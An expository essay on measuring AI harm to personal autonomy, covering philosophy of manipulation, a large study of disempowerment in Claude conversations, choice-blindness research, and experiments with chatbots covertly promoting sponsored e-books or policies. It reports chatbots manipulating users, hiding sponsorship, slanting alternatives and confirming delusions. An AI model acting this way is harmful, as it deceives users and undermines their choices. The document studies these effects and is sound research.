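The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides autonomy into authenticity (having beliefs and values of one's own), agency (being able to act on them) and competence (the understanding, planning and self-control that both require). The report adds that researchers have not agreed on how to define or assess autonomy in people's dealings with AI.

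### What makes a decision someone's own

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt notes that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also wish that the desire did not move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he is not governing himself. On a strict version of this view, an addict who has no objection to his addiction is autonomous, even if he could not resist the urge.

Critics ask why the higher desire should be decisive. If it counts only because a still higher desire supports it, the same question arises about that one, without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two kinds of reply. Frankfurt's is structural and depends on how a person's desires fit together. Gerald Dworkin's is procedural and also depends on how she came to approve of her motives. Her approval does not count if other people produced it by manipulating her.

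Suppose a chatbot persuades a man over several months to avoid his friends, and he now fully approves of wanting to avoid them. On Frankfurt's view his withdrawal is his own, but on Dworkin's it may not be, depending on how the chatbot persuaded him. A researcher who agrees with Frankfurt could just ask the man how he feels about his motives, while one who agrees with Dworkin would also need to read the conversations.

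The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes two further accounts of autonomy. On one, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they are doing. On the other, self-government depends on the ability to examine one's motives in light of one's other beliefs and desires. Someone can be badly misinformed and still have that ability, but she lacks it if other people are directly manipulating her reasoning.

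### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. A chatbot with a secret sales target fits this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that guilt trips and nagging fit it less well, since the person being manipulated usually knows exactly what is going on. The companion chatbots that begged users not to leave also fit it less well, because they hid very little.

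Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something of little relevance. The definition covers lies and attempts to make someone feel misplaced guilt. It fits plain pressure less well, such as a friend's threat to sulk, because pressure may involve no trickery. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this leaves unclear what the two have in common.

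In one of Moti Gorin's examples, a man who stands to inherit a fortune gives a religious acquaintance sound arguments against the existence of God, knowing that the acquaintance would see no reason to live if he stopped believing. The acquaintance reasons carefully, loses his faith and kills himself. If this is manipulation, then manipulation can consist entirely of sound arguments, and checking a chatbot's arguments for errors would not always detect it.

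### A trick that makes someone richer

Suppose the woman with the savings plan is leaning towards the worse fund, and this time the adviser has instructions to get her into the better one. It falsely tells her that she has thirty seconds left to join the better fund, instead of explaining the fees. She panics, clicks on it and earns six pence more than she would have otherwise, which a payoff measure records as a small benefit.

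Many people would say that something bad has happened to her all the same. The argument for this can be set out in steps:

1. The adviser got the woman to choose the fund by subverting her reasoning.
2. People have an interest in settling their own affairs by their own reasoning, apart from their interest in how things turn out.
3. Subverting someone's reasoning about her own affairs sets back that interest, even if she ends up with the best option.
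4. A setback to someone's interests is a harm.
5. The adviser therefore harmed the woman, although she earned more.

The first step is true because of how the example is set up, and the fourth is true by the accounting formula's definition of "harm", so the dispute is about the second and third steps.

In favour of the second, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that many people consider autonomy an important part of a good life, and some consider it indispensable. Many people would refuse if a wise stranger offered to arrange their career and marriage by undetectable tricks, even with better results than they would achieve themselves. A sceptic can reply that they would refuse because they doubt the stranger's wisdom. And even if people have a strong interest in choosing their own spouses, they may have only a slight interest in choosing their own index funds. The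 argument shows at most that the woman suffered some harm, not that the harm outweighs six pence.

Sarah Buss has challenged the third step's link between manipulation and lost autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not always object to manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. The usual answer, that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their goals, doesn't work here because the woman wanted the fund that would earn her the most and got it. A better answer is that her success had nothing to do with her own judgement, since she would have clicked on the worse fund if the adviser had attached the same false deadline to it.

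Manipulation can also increase a person's autonomy in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that improves her critical thinking. The manipulation compromises her decision to take the course, but the course helps her make many later decisions well. A study that scored autonomy as a single quantity would subtract the loss from the gain and report only a benefit to the student.

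### Wronging someone without harming her

Another response is that the adviser wronged the woman but did not harm her. To harm someone is to leave her worse off, whereas to wrong her is to violate a duty owed to her. If a stranger lets himself into your house while you are away, sits in your armchair for an hour and leaves everything as it was, he has wronged you without leaving you worse off. On this view, the false deadline wronged the woman in the same way.

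In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023, abstract on Soziopolis), Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong because it violates people's rights against interference by others, which she distinguishes from rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Her position can explain why manipulation that helps its target may still be objectionable, without assuming a hidden injury. Opponents can ask why people would have such a right if it protected nothing that was good for them.

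The two views call for different studies. If the trick harms the woman, that harm belongs in the total alongside lost money and wasted time. Researchers then need to know which participants' reasoning the adviser subverted, because a participant who saw through the false deadline suffered no such harm. As with other harms, researchers would also have to subtract any that occurs in the control group.

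If the trick wrongs her without harming her, it does not belong in a total of harms, and no gain in payoff cancels it. Researchers should then record how the adviser treated everyone, probably including the people it failed to fool, since trying to trick someone can also wrong her. Whether the trick harms her or only wrongs her, researchers have to look at how the adviser persuaded people as well as what those people chose.

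The difference also matters in law. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company whose chatbot tricked customers into good investments could argue that it had harmed nobody. Akbulut and colleagues would reject that defence because they treat process harm as a separate category.

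### Signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

Thought experiments can't show how often people lose autonomy in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to find out, analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's Claude over eight days in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

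A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. They first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. They then used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it was at least moderate, they also used the larger model to check for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

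| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe rating | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

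These figures are rough. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The rates in the table's last column are also so low that even a low error rate could matter. The 0.018% is about 270 conversations, and a model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would account for 150 of them.

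Where beliefs were at risk, users typically sought agreement from the AI, got it, and built on it. The AI rarely fabricated anything outright. Where actions were at risk, users asked what to say, accepted a complete script and came back for the next one. Little of this resembles the adviser with the false deadline. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not in itself a loss of autonomy, since patients defer to doctors for good reasons. On Frankfurt's view, a man who wants a chatbot to run his love life, and is content to want this, may have lost no autonomy.

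### Approval and regret

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than average. A company that used approval to measure whether people remained in charge of their own lives would tend to score the riskier conversations higher.

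The ratings don't prove that people like being disempowered, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who give ratings may also be unusual. Still, if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, their ratings would probably have been lower.

Ratings were above average where there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their own values. The method partly produced the second result, because the model used regret as one of the signs that users had acted this way.

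Some users who came to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, so a monetary measure taken over a long enough period would have recorded part of the damage. Most still voiced these beliefs and, as one would expect, expressed no regret. By contrast, users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once, typically with remarks such as "It wasn't me."

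Each transcript covers one conversation, so it shows little of what happens to the person later. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice, leaves her husband and regrets it two years later is unlikely to return to the conversation to say so. The researchers therefore think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low. But another woman who left may have been right about her husband, and the transcript contains only her side. The study also has no control group, so it can't rule out that some of the people with delusions would have acted on them without AI. A single conversation also can't show whether someone's judgement is getting worse.

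### When losing a skill matters

A decline in skill is easier to measure than a decline in autonomy, but Sharma and colleagues argue that the two are different. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill, yet she is just as able to go where she wants. They argue that losing a skill reduces a person's power over her own life only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, to work out what she values or to act accordingly.

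*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to worry more about chatbots than calculators. A calculator replaces one narrow skill and is almost always right, whereas people use chatbots for reasoning, writing, judgement and emotional problems, and chatbots are not yet reliable in all of these. Someone whose critical thinking has weakened may also be worse at noticing when the chatbot is wrong.

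The woman with the savings plan loses little autonomy if she forgets how to work out a percentage fee but can still tell when an adviser is dodging her questions. She loses more if she no longer thinks to check what an adviser tells her, even if she can still do the arithmetic and would do well in a maths test.

The evidence of decline is still limited. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is worrying for patients whose clinic loses access to the software, but it is weak evidence that the clinicians had less control over their own decisions. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. Such a survey can't show whether the heavier use or the lower critical thinking came first, and people who rate themselves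 low may be more modest rather than less capable.

### What each measure would miss

Researchers can rate how an adviser influenced someone by reading transcripts, as Sharma and colleagues did, or by counting manipulative cues. These ratings could catch the false deadline, even though the woman gained from it, if the rater knew it was false. They would miss both manipulation by sound argument and a slow decline in judgement that came from honest help. Like the cue counts in the policy conversations, they show what the adviser did but not whether it worked.

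Self-report scales ask people whether their choices feel like their own. They suit Frankfurt's view best, because on that view autonomy depends on a person's attitude to her motives. They would often miss hidden influence, because people haven't noticed it. Wakeman's *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* draws on psychological research suggesting that people lack direct access to their own mental processes. If so, they may be wrong about both what moved them and why they approve of a motive. People may also feel more in control after being misled, as many of the people with conspiracy theories apparently did.

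Researchers test unaided judgement by giving people a new problem to solve without the AI. For example, they could randomly assign savers to spend a month with either a chatbot that names the best product or one that explains how to compare products, then ask both groups to choose between new funds without help. Such a test could reveal a lasting decline, but the woman who fell for the false deadline would pass it easily, because being tricked once did not damage her skills. It would also miss borrowed values, which can't be marked right or wrong, and it could count the loss of a skill nobody needs any more as harm. A second round with a biased adviser would come closer to testing autonomy, because it would show whether people can still recognise bad advice.

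Older studies of reliance often use the weight of advice, which records how far someone moves towards what an adviser tells her:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the woman first guesses that fees will cost her £200, the adviser says £600 and she settles on £500, the weight is 300/400 = 0.75. The weight would be the same whether the adviser had explained the fees honestly or frightened her. The measure also needs a number for each answer, but long conversations with a chatbot often have no clear moment of decision, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A user may accept the chatbot's framing of a problem but reject its conclusion.

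Experiments that record payoffs can also provide evidence of lost autonomy if they randomize what the adviser promotes. In the dominated-fund experiment, the share of investors who chose the better fund was 52.8 percentage points higher when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted that fund than when it promoted the worse one. If nobody chose a fund just to defy the chatbot, this difference is the share of people who would have taken whichever fund it promoted. The share was 31.3% for human advisers. About half of the chatbot's investors therefore chose their fund because the chatbot promoted it, including some who chose the better fund and whom a payoff score would count only as successes.

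This does not show that the chatbot manipulated half of the investors, because following an adviser they have good reason to trust can be a reasonable use of people's own judgement. Researchers would have to read the conversations to find out what reasons these investors had.

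## Losses that participants endorse

Monetary measures can also record a harm where none occurred. People who spend more, give money away or take a risk after talking to an AI system are often content with their decision, and some have good reason to be.

Three hypothetical people each end up with less money after talking to a chatbot. A man gives £10 to a hospice after the chatbot tells him what hospices do with small gifts. He cares about hospices because one looked after his father. A woman pays £90 for running shoes instead of £60 because the chatbot asked about her sore toes and suggested a wider pair, which fits. A retired engineer stakes £20 on a one-in-four chance of winning £100 and loses. The chatbot had explained the odds correctly, and he could afford the loss.

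A study that counted lost money as harm would record £10 for the man, £30 for the woman and £20 for the engineer. The first two figures seem plainly wrong, since the man wanted to help the hospice and the woman wanted shoes that don't hurt. The engineer's case is harder because he didn't want to lose his bet, and losing it left him worse off. But the bet returned £25 on average for a £20 stake, and he knew the risk when he took it, so his bad luck is a poor reason to call the advice harmful.

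### Three grades of endorsement

Endorsement is a person's approval of their own choice. How much it proves depends on what the person knew when they gave it.

- Satisfaction at the time is approval given straight after the choice, when the person knows little more than the adviser told them.
- Approval after disclosure is approval given once the person has learned that someone was trying to influence them, and how.
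- Approval after informed reflection also requires accurate information about what the person got and what they turned down, time to think about it and, ideally, some experience of the result.

A woman who buys wide running shoes on a chatbot's recommendation may be satisfied when she pays, and she may still approve when she learns that the chatbot earns a commission on them. She can judge the purchase much better after she has run in the shoes for a month and seen what else the shop had in her size.

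Participants' satisfaction at the time is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that they were not harmed. Most investors in the dominated-fund experiment were satisfied with advice that cost them money, and Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put their autonomy at risk. The investors were satisfied because they were wrong about which fund was better. Telling them that the chatbot favoured one provider would not have corrected this mistake, because they would still have had to work out the fees.

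### From payment to harm

The case against inferring harm from a payment has three steps:

1. If someone gives up money for something she values more, and gets it, the payment does not harm her.
2. She pays the same sum whether or not this is so.
3. The sum alone therefore does not show that she was harmed.

The words "and gets it" are needed because a donor can value a cause and still get nothing for her money. If researchers invented the campaign group she gives to, as they did in the Google DeepMind studies, her gift cannot advance her cause.

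This conclusion doesn't imply that payments are harmless, since another man might give the same £10 because the chatbot made him feel ashamed. The argument applies mainly to monetary commitments, where the money buys something, and much less to true payoff losses. The woman with the savings plan got nothing in exchange for her six pence, so she had no sensible reason to accept the loss.

Most objections are to the first step, because it takes people's values as given. Hardship or the adviser's influence may have produced those values.

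### Preferences that adapt

People often stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster used "adaptive preferences" to mean an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Others use the term more broadly, for any case in which people are more content than their circumstances warrant.

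Suppose a woman works nights and can rarely see her friends. Over a year she comes to think friendship is overrated, and she happily pays £15 a month for an AI companion. The first step of the argument implies that the fee does not harm her. A critic can reply that she values the companion so highly only because she has given up on something better, and that her contentment is a sign of that loss.

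The critic may be right about her life but still be wrong about the fee. Whether the companion harms her depends on how she would have fared without it. If her working hours would have kept her from her friends anyway, the companion may be the best thing available to her, and taking it away would leave her with neither the companion nor her friends. The objection is much stronger if the companion encouraged her to think little of her friends. In that case it helped create the preference it now satisfies, and without it she might be seeing them at weekends.

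Influence studies regularly face this second possibility because their purpose is to change what people want. If a chatbot persuades a man to care about a cause and he then approves of his donation, his approval may be just another effect of the persuasion. Researchers need a way to distinguish manipulation from the influence of, say, a good teacher. They can't ignore every approval that someone else helped to produce. A student may love poetry because of her teacher, and nobody concludes that the poetry books she bought were a waste of money.

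### Christman's test

John Christman proposed that whether a preference is a person's own depends on its history, as judged by that person. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman made a crucial advance by adding this historical component to the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. In the version he gives in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she came to have it would make her disavow it and feel deeply alienated from it. His example is a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory that her devotion began with kidnapping and torture. If remembering this would make her reject the cause, her devotion is not autonomous.

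Someone is alienated from a desire, in Christman's sense, when she feels bad about it, experiences it as an outside force and wants to get rid of it. Mild regret is not enough. She can have mixed feelings about her other desires without being alienated from them, because Christman accepts that people live with some inner conflict.

Christman's test applies to the preference, not the method that produced it. Suppose the man who gave to the hospice learns that the chatbot raised the subject because it had read his messages about his father. He may be furious that it read them and still be glad he gave. In that case, his wish to give is his own by Christman's standard.

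Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes the opening condition of an earlier version of the test. A person fails that condition if she resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. A boy who fought against his piano lessons and grew up to love the piano would fail it, but he passes the later test if he is happy with how he turned out.

Christman adds that the reflection must not itself be distorted. Approval doesn't count if drugs, intimidation or a very restrictive education would have guaranteed it. Without this requirement, the most thorough manipulation would always pass the test, because its victims would approve of everything about it. But it also means researchers can't just ask people whether they approve and accept the answer. They first have to decide whether the chatbot has left a person able to think freely about the matter,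 which is much of what they wanted to use the test to find out.

Reflecting on a commitment can also damage it. Christman imagines someone who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever. Similarly, a donor might lose her enthusiasm for a cause she had good reason to support if researchers question her closely about her motives. People can also be wrong about themselves. Christman cites the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who persuades himself that his love for his cousin is only friendly concern. Christman discusses these difficulties at length but still holds that political institutions should treat citizens as the main authorities on their own values.

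A further problem for studies of AI influence is that the test suits lasting traits and commitments better than small purchases. Hardly anyone feels deeply alienated from a wish for running shoes, and the woman could conclude that she had wasted £30 without rejecting any part of herself. For small purchases, it is more useful to ask whether she would still make the same choice if she knew how the chatbot had steered her.

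### Reasons for choices people did not make

Asking people about their choices works only if their answers reflect what they think. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

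Participants pointed out only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. The share was at most 26% when swaps they mentioned later were included. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited features that only the substituted face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

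People also fail to notice swapped choices when the material is written. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, and sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu also cites studies in which accepting a swap affected people's later choices, and in which reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. A person who defends a choice she didn't make may therefore come to prefer it.

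*Choice blindness in financial decision making* tested choice blindness in decisions about investments and pensions. Among participants who didn't notice that their choices had been swapped, only 20% of responses implied a significant change in preferences, while 62% were consistent with the original preferences.

Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that the effect was real, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen and reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When researchers later told them there had been swaps and asked which trials were affected, the total rose to 92%. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they had not reported,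 a sign of surprise. When 23 other people judged photographs of faces, about a quarter of the swaps still went unreported both during the experiment and afterwards.

Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap while it was going on. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight had still given reasons for the supposed choice. People therefore seem less blind to their own preferences, but their explanations are no better as evidence of endorsement. If a participant will justify a choice she knows she didn't make, a researcher can learn little from her justification of a purchase that a chatbot suggested.

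The choices in these experiments mattered little to the people making them. Someone who has supported a hospice for years would probably object if a researcher thanked him for giving to a different charity. In the photograph experiment, people were more likely to report a swap when they had felt confident about their choice. But many influence studies also use small, unfamiliar decisions, so researchers have good reason to prefer a test of endorsement that requires people to give something up.

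### Choosing an e-book with a persuasive chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used such a test in their experiments with e-books. The 2,012 participants, all Americans who regularly read e-books, could each choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495 with an average price of $7.40. For each participant, the researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown and labelled them as sponsored.

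Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and recommended five books at a time. In one version, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. In the other versions, it also tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these didn't tell people, another showed a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and a third was instructed to be so subtle that nobody would notice.

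Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1. The researchers next explained the purpose of the study and revealed which books were sponsored. After this debriefing, participants made the same decision again, and their second answer determined what they received.

| Version | People | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept the book after debriefing |
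|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 402 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 403 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 404 | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot, told to be subtle | 403 | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Compared with the search page, the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to its success. The neutral chatbot did not significantly raise the share above that of the search page, so the persuasion mattered much more than the conversational format.

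Participants who used the persuasive chatbot were also happier with the experience than those who used the search page (4.16 out of 5, against 3.85). When the researchers offered participants a dollar for their book, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

The debriefing led some people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot to give up their book. Of the roughly 152 who had kept it, 26 now took the dollar, while five people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among people who had used the search page, ten switched to the dollar and five to the book, a change small enough to be due to chance.

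### Whether steering meant a worse book

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship was no reason to suspect that a book wouldn't sell as well on its merits, as it might be if a company had paid the chatbot to promote it. On average, the sponsored book matched the reader's request as well as the other four, and a reader whom the chatbot steered towards it could easily have ended up with a book she liked better than her own first choice.

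Steering could still have done harm even though the sponsored books were chosen at random. If people are good at picking the book they will enjoy most, moving them to a random alternative will usually leave them with a slightly worse match, but they may lose nothing if they choose on little more than a cover and a short description. Participants rated their confidence that the book suited them at 3.79 out of 5 after talking to the persuasive chatbot and 3.85 after using the search page, a gap that could easily be chance.

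The people who gave those ratings had been given a slanted account of the alternatives. The persuasive chatbots often added caveats about the unsponsored books or described them so flatly that there seemed no reason to read them. Both tactics were associated with more people choosing the sponsored book. Readers don't learn what was good about the other books by being told which one was sponsored.

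The offer of a dollar also couldn't show whether participants would have preferred a different book, because they could swap theirs only for cash. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $1.20 and would have chosen one worth $1.80 to her if the chatbot had been neutral. She should keep the sponsored book both before and after the debriefing, because it is worth more to her than the dollar. She then appears to endorse her choice, although the steering cost her 60 cents. To detect this loss, researchers would have to let participants exchange their book for any other they had seen, with fair descriptions of each.

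### Conviction, low stakes or attachment

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction". They argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would readily have given up the book for cash, but the participants did so no more often than anyone else.

The persuasive chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by about 39 percentage points over the search page, so it probably steered at least that share of participants to a different book. If those participants had been only half as likely as search users to keep their chosen book, the overall share who kept theirs would have been about six points lower with the chatbot than with search. It was 4.6 points higher, and the 95% interval for the difference (−4.7 to 13.8) excludes a six-point drop.

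But preferring a book to a dollar doesn't take much conviction. In every version, most participants took the dollar. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash, which suggests that most of those who turned down $1 valued their book at between $1 and $2. Someone may keep a book worth $1.50 to her without feeling strongly about it, and her decision is a poor guide to how she would feel about a pension or a car.

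The result could also arise because people tend to value things more once they have chosen them, whatever led to the choice. If this attachment accounts for most decisions to keep the book, similar shares of people would keep it in all versions even if the persuasive chatbot had given people worse matches. Researchers could check by giving some participants a random book from those they had seen and offering them the same dollar. If these participants kept it as often as people who had chosen for themselves, keeping a book would be weak evidence that it suited its owner.

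The change after the debriefing is just as hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues attribute it to psychological reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed. Someone who takes the dollar because she resents the chatbot may still want the book. In Christman's terms, she may be rejecting the method rather than the preference. The results for the neutral chatbot support this reading. Although it hadn't argued for anything, the share of its users who kept their book fell by 3.2 points after the debriefing. The share fell by 5.2 points for the persuasive chatbot, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

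The figure of one in seven could also understate the share of steered participants who changed their minds. It covers everyone who kept a book, including those who would have chosen the same one anyway, and the published results do not separate sponsored books from the rest. If steered participants kept their books as often as the others, they made up about 59 of the 152 keepers. If the whole net fall of 21 people came from this group, more than a third of the steered keepers withdrew their approval. If those who changed their minds did so because they disliked being deceived, the share among the steered would be closer to one in seven.

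Even the decision after the debriefing falls short of informed reflection, because participants made it within minutes and before reading any of their book. For logistical reasons, the researchers paid people the price of the book instead of sending it, so they could not ask a month later whether readers had enjoyed it. Participants did not know about this change when they chose, so it doesn't affect the other results.

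### Disclosure before the choice

Another way to test endorsement is to tell people about the influence before they make up their minds, so that they have no earlier choice to defend. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) did this with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for government policies. A third of the participants received no notice, a third saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. The quoted instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

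The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who had no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw only the label, and 6.3 points among those who also saw its instructions. Knowing the chatbot's purpose in advance therefore halved its effect, whereas learning the e-book chatbot's purpose afterwards led only about one in seven keepers to change their minds.

The timing may explain part of this contrast, but the studies also differ in other ways. One concerned opinions about a policy, which cost nothing to change, and the other concerned books. The e-book study also warned one group in advance, with little effect. That warning said that the chatbot would promote some products, which shoppers may expect anyway, while the card told people exactly what the chatbot was trying to do and that it would conceal this.

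It is reasonable to treat the 6.3 points that remained with the card as influence people endorsed, since those participants changed their minds knowing what the chatbot was trying to do. It is less clear that people would have rejected the influence behind the 6.3 points that disappeared. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, and some people may have dismissed good arguments because of their source. They might have accepted the same arguments from a friend, and been glad to hear them.

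## Regret and reversal as measures of harm

People sometimes find out only later that a chatbot steered them badly. They may then regret their choice and may try to reverse it by cancelling an order or asking for a refund. Researchers can measure both reactions. Regret can cover losses of any kind, including lost evenings and damaged friendships. Reversals are actions, so counting them doesn't rely on how people describe their feelings.

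### What people regret

People regret a result when they wish things had turned out better. The retired engineer who lost £20 on a good bet may regret the result without thinking he was wrong to bet. People regret a choice when they believe they should have decided differently, given what they knew or could easily have found out. The woman with the savings plan would regret her choice if she worked out the fees. People can also regret how someone led them to a choice. The woman with the running shoes may love them and still wish the chatbot had mentioned its commission.

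Someone who follows an AI's advice and regrets only the result was probably just unlucky. Regret about the choice itself is better evidence that the advice left the person worse off, while regret about having been influenced by the AI is mainly relevant to autonomy.

Researchers define regret differently. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) defines it by results, as the bad feeling people have when they learn that an option they passed up would have turned out better. *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) quotes an older definition on which "regret stems from bad decisions". *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) separates the feeling of regret from the judgement that one chose badly. A researcher who asks only how bad people feel would overlook someone who calmly concludes that she picked the wrong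 fund. Buchanan and colleagues add that researchers generally measure regret with improvised, unvalidated questions.

### The Decision Regret Scale

The Decision Regret Scale, a validated questionnaire from medicine, measures "distress or remorse" after a health decision (Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, *Decision Regret Scale*). Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested it on four groups of patients in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* because they could find no reliable measure of regret about such decisions.

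People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring. Researchers subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25, which gives a number from 0 to 100. They reverse the numbers for the two negative statements, so that 100 always means the most regret, and then average all five. Suppose the woman with the savings plan answers after learning about the fees:

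| Statement (one slightly shortened) | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Disagree (4) | 75 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Agree (2) | 75 |
| I would make the same choice again | Disagree (4) | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree (5) | 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Disagree (4) | 75 |

Her score is 300 / 5 = 60, although she denies that the choice did her much harm. Four of the five statements are mainly about the choice, one is about its effects, and none is about how she came to make it. Someone who is furious about a hidden commission but happy with her shoes could therefore score zero. Researchers who study influence would have to add a statement such as "I object to the way the adviser persuaded me".

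Brehaut and colleagues found that patients answered the five statements consistently (Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and had felt more conflicted about it (0.31 to 0.52). The correlation with quality of life was weaker, at −0.25 to −0.27, so regret and quality of life shared only about 7% of their variation. A very ill patient may have chosen well, so this weak correlation isn't a fault in the scale, but it is a reason not to read a score of 60 as twice the harm of a score of 30.

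A person's regret score also varies from one test to the next. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an agreement of 0.71 out of 1 between patients' scores when they were tested twice. That is acceptable for comparing groups, but individual scores are still quite noisy.

Regret scores have no standard cutoff. According to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as an important level of it. A patient who agrees, rather than strongly agrees, that her decision was right, and gives the most favourable answer to everything else, scores 5 and counts as regretful under the first cutoff. A patient who gives the milder favourable answer to all five statements scores exactly 25, just short of important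 regret. A headline such as "40% of users regretted the AI's advice" therefore means little without the cutoff and the control group's figure.

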